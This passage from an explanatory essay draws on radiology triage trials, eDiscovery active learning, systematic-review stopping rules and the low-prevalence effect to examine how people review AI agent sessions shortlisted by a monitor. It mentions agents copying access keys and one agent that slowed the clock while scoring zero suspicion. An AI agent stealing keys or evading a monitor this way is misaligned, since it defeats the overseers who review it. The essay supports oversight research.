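The time saved by flagging a scan depends on how long it would otherwise have waited. Ginat (2021), in *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, compared 1,829 flagged head scans with 6,894 unflagged ones. Radiologists opened flagged scans sooner for outpatients and patients on hospital wards. The difference was not significant for emergency patients, whose scans probably get quick attention anyway.

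Reordering alone doesn't save reading time. Suppose 20 scans are waiting and each takes six minutes to read. If the software moves the last one to the front, that patient waits 114 minutes less and the other 19 each wait six minutes more, also 114 minutes in total. This is worthwhile if the scan shows a bleed. But if the software misses a bleed in the next scan in line and moves four others ahead of it, that patient waits 24 minutes longer. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) therefore estimates the delays for other patients as well as the time saved.

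### Faster reports without faster diagnoses

Savage, Tanwar and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage*, found no benefit from software that flagged suspected bleeds in a pop-up window. Radiologists at one centre read 3,716 head scans without the software and, a few months later, 6,238 with it. The average time to report a bleed was 147 minutes without the software and 150 with it. Radiologists found about 99% of the bleeds in both periods, which left little room for improvement. Their false-alarm rate rose from 0.2% to 0.7%. The study was not randomised, so a heavier workload in the second period could have hidden a gain in speed. About one scan in five showed a bleed, which also limits how far any one of these scans can move up the queue.

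The LungIMPACT trial is much stronger evidence. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) analysed 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors and other primary-care staff had requested from five English hospital trusts. Radiologists could see the AI's findings on every X-ray. On randomly chosen days, the software also flagged suspicious X-rays in the worklist so that radiologists could read them first. The trial therefore isolates the effect of prioritisation.

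| Median time from the X-ray | With prioritisation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| To the radiology report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| To a CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| To the start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Reports arrived 13 hours sooner, but most of the wait for a diagnosis came after the report. Only 172 patients had a CT scan on the same day as the X-ray, about half in each group. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, staff reported X-rays immediately and sent patients for a CT scan the same day. The median time to diagnosis was 32 days, compared with 63 under the usual procedure. Faster reports seem to help only if the next step can also happen sooner. LungIMPACT doesn't rule out a useful effect, because the uncertainty interval for time to diagnosis ran from 17% shorter to 16% longer.

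### Cancers that the software called normal

Doctors diagnosed lung cancer in 558 of the patients. The software had called 55 of their X-rays normal, so those patients could not have benefited from prioritisation.

| Radiologist's report | AI's finding | Cancers | Median days to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 |
| Abnormal | Normal | 22 | 50 |
| Normal | Abnormal | 53 | 106 |
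| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 |

When the radiologist reported an abnormality that the AI had missed, diagnosis took 50 days, not significantly longer than when both had found something. Reading every X-ray therefore protected some patients whom the software had ranked low. When both called the X-ray normal, diagnosis took almost six months. Woznitza and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and it combines days with and without prioritisation, so it can't show that a low rank caused the delay. Some tumours may not have been visible yet.

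### How continuous active learning works

In a lawsuit, one side may have to search hundreds of thousands of emails for those that the other side is entitled to see. *Continuous active learning* ranks them and uses each decision by a human reviewer to improve the ranking. Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, describe a version that works as follows:

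1. A person supplies one relevant document, or writes an artificial one based on the request.
2. The software adds 100 random documents and temporarily treats them as irrelevant, which nearly all of them will be if relevant documents are rare.
3. It trains a model to tell the two groups apart and ranks the unread documents.
4. A person reads the documents at the top and labels each one relevant or irrelevant. The first batch contains one document, and each later batch is about 10% larger, or at least one document larger.
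5. The software adds these labels to its training data, replaces the 100 random documents with new ones, and trains the model again.
6. The loop repeats until people have found enough relevant documents.

The ranking can save a lot of reading. With an earlier version of the method, people had to review 6,000 to 11,000 of the 569,034 emails in the collection, or about 1% to 2%, to find 75% of the relevant ones on four legal test topics. However, a wrong label can do more harm than it would on a fixed shortlist, because the model may rank similar documents lower.

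### Relevant documents that reviewers rejected

Even an excellent ranking helps only if reviewers recognise the relevant documents when they reach them. The law firm Redgrave used 45,004 documents from an archive on the opioid industry to compare a generative AI tool with a team of junior lawyers who worked through a list ranked by active learning. An expert labelled a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant ones. Judged by those labels, the AI tool found 88% of the relevant documents and the lawyers' review found 64%.

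Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, object that the second figure counts only documents that the lawyers also labelled relevant. The ranked list showed the lawyers 97% of the relevant documents, but they rejected about a third of these, which gives the published 64% (97% × 66%). If the lawyers had also made the final decision on the AI tool's selections, its result would have dropped to 59.5%.

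The 97% is weak evidence of the ranking's quality, because the lawyers read 34,409 documents, about three-quarters of the collection. They also may not have been wrong to reject so many, since relevance is partly a matter of opinion. In earlier studies that Cormack and Grossman cite, two professional reviewers judged the same documents, and of those that at least one reviewer called relevant, only 16% to 35% were called relevant by both. Even one expert who judged the same documents twice agreed with himself on only 60% to 81%. Reviewers of AI agents may disagree less about whether an agent stole a key, but probably not about whether it went "too far".

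### Deciding when to stop

People can greatly overestimate how much they have found. In a study by Blair and Maron that Cormack and Grossman recount, lawyers and paralegals searched until they believed they had at least 75% of the documents relevant to each of 51 requests, but they had only about 20%. Around 80% of the documents they retrieved were relevant, so they saw little in the results to make them suspect a problem.

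Medical researchers also have to decide when to stop reading in *systematic reviews*, which aim to include every relevant study on a question. In *When to stop reviewing*, Kempny, Annac and colleagues (2026) tested ASReview, a program that re-ranks the unread studies after each decision. They simulated 35,000 screenings using five completed reviews and measured how much a person would have to read to find every relevant study.

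| Completed review | Records | Relevant | Average share read to find all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bos | 4,878 | 10 | 2.9% |
| Hall | 8,793 | 104 | 13.0% |
| van der Waal | 1,970 | 33 | 38.2% |
| Appenzeller-Herzog | 2,873 | 26 | 43.1% |
| Donners | 975 | 74 | 76.9% |

Finding every study is a very strict standard, because one oddly worded abstract can determine the result. But the table shows why a fixed rule such as "read the top 20%" can't work for every collection.

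Stopping after a long run of irrelevant records was also unreliable. The run that reviewers would have had to read through averaged 2% of the records in the Bos review and 31% in the Appenzeller-Herzog review. Kempny and colleagues mention a team that stopped screening a collection of 35,353 records after 100 irrelevant ones in a row and later found more relevant studies among the records it had skipped.

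A third rule estimates the number of relevant studies from a random sample and stops the screening when people have found that many. It worked in only 2% of the simulations. In 58% it stopped too early, in one case missing 84 studies. In about 40% the estimate was higher than the true number, so people would have read everything without reaching it. The estimate is very coarse when there are few relevant studies. The Bos review has ten, so a 10% sample contains one on average, and the estimate can only be 0, 10, 20 and so on.

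Some teams combine several stopping rules. For *The AI risk repository*, a database of risks from AI, reviewers aimed to continue until they had found all the key papers, screened more than 10% of the records, screened at least twice as many records as they estimated were relevant, and seen 50 irrelevant records in a row. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) proposes stopping when the studies found so far are enough to support a decision. This greatly reduced the reading and usually led to the same conclusion as the full evidence. The method suits a question such as how accurate a medical test is, but not a search for every agent that copied an access key.

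### Sampling what nobody read

A random sample of the unread documents gives a direct estimate of how many relevant ones the review missed. Suppose a team reads the top 10,000 of 50,000 documents and finds 1,800 relevant ones. It then reads a random 1,000 of the remaining 40,000 and finds five more, or 0.5%. This suggests that the unread part contained about 200 relevant documents, so the detection rate was about 1,800 / 2,000, or 90%. Because the estimate depends on only five documents, the true number missed could plausibly be from 65 to 465, which gives a detection rate between 79% and 97%.

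The method is much weaker for rare misbehaviour. In the copied-key example, the shortlist of 100 sessions contains 11 bad ones and leaves nine among the 9,900 unread sessions. Reading a random 1,000 of those would take 250 hours, with a 38% chance of finding no bad sessions. If it found none, the company could conclude only that it had probably missed no more than about 28. Assuming reviewers had recognised all 11 on the shortlist, the detection rate could then be anywhere from 28% to 100%.

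The estimate also depends on the people who read the sample. If they reject a third of the real cases, as the junior lawyers did, the estimate will be a third too low. They may also read less carefully if they know that the model ranked these cases low, so it would help to mix them with high-ranked ones. A random sample takes time to read, but it can reveal misbehaviour that the monitor doesn't recognise at all, as when the agent slowed down the clock and got a suspicion score of 0.

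### Why people miss rare things

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2005) drew attention to it. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that in later experiments, making targets rarer raised the miss rate from about 10% to 30% or 40%.

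Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was about 1.8 standard deviations stricter, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) did not change consistently. Experts and novices did not differ significantly. The true shift is probably smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects, which is often a sign that studies with weak results went unpublished.

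Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested the effect in a working hospital. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload, where about 1% of cases had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in one sitting, knowing it was a study, they missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six.

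The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the later session, although that difference could be due to chance. By the usual formulas, the criterion was 0.44 higher in the clinic and d′ was lower, at 1.4 instead of 1.8, so a stricter criterion may not be the whole explanation. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute misses of rare targets mainly to lapses of attention. The setting may also have mattered, because Evans and colleagues compared everyday work with a laboratory session.

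### What a shortlist does to the lower ranks

A shortlist should reduce the low-prevalence effect by making real cases more common in what people read. In the copied-key example, it raises the share of bad sessions from 0.2% to 11%. Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 2, treats misses and false alarms as equally bad, and has evidence independent of the monitor's. With the ideal cutoff for each set, this reviewer would confirm about 2% of the bad sessions in a random pile and 48% of those on the shortlist. The real gain is probably smaller, because people adjust their cutoffs less than they should.

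But real cases also become rarer further down the list. The session with the copied key is number 72, and a reviewer who has just cleared 30 sessions in a row may expect it to be harmless too. No published experiment appears to have tested this by showing reviewers the same case at different positions on a ranked list. In LungIMPACT, radiologists reported as normal 60% of the cancers that the AI had called normal, but only 11% of those it had flagged. This could reflect a tendency to dismiss low-ranked cases, but it would also happen if the AI and the radiologists both missed the tumours that were hardest to see.

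Reviewers of AI agents might even make the opposite mistake and start to confirm milder cases towards the end of a list, because they seldom learn whether they were right. In experiments that Caruso and colleagues discuss, people who classified items one at a time without feedback broadened their definition of a target as targets became rarer, while people who received feedback became stricter. A company could test for both mistakes by secretly moving some sessions up or down the list and comparing reviewers' decisions.

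A ranking puts something at the top even when nothing is wrong, so a shortlist can lead to false accusations in a week without any misbehaviour. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with the same weakness. Participants had to choose the item that looked most like the target instead of saying whether a target was present. This eliminated the low-prevalence effect, but participants also chose an item on every trial that had no target. The effect returned when other researchers added a second question about whether the chosen item was a target.

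Planting known cases can make people more alert. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, students detected more rare targets when the researchers mixed in extra ones and pointed them out afterwards, and false alarms did not increase. The benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the planted ones, so planted examples of stolen keys might not help reviewers notice a new kind of misbehaviour. Planting can also increase false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planted targets helped people find more tumours in a simulation of breast screening, but nearly tripled false alarms in one experiment, to about 20%.
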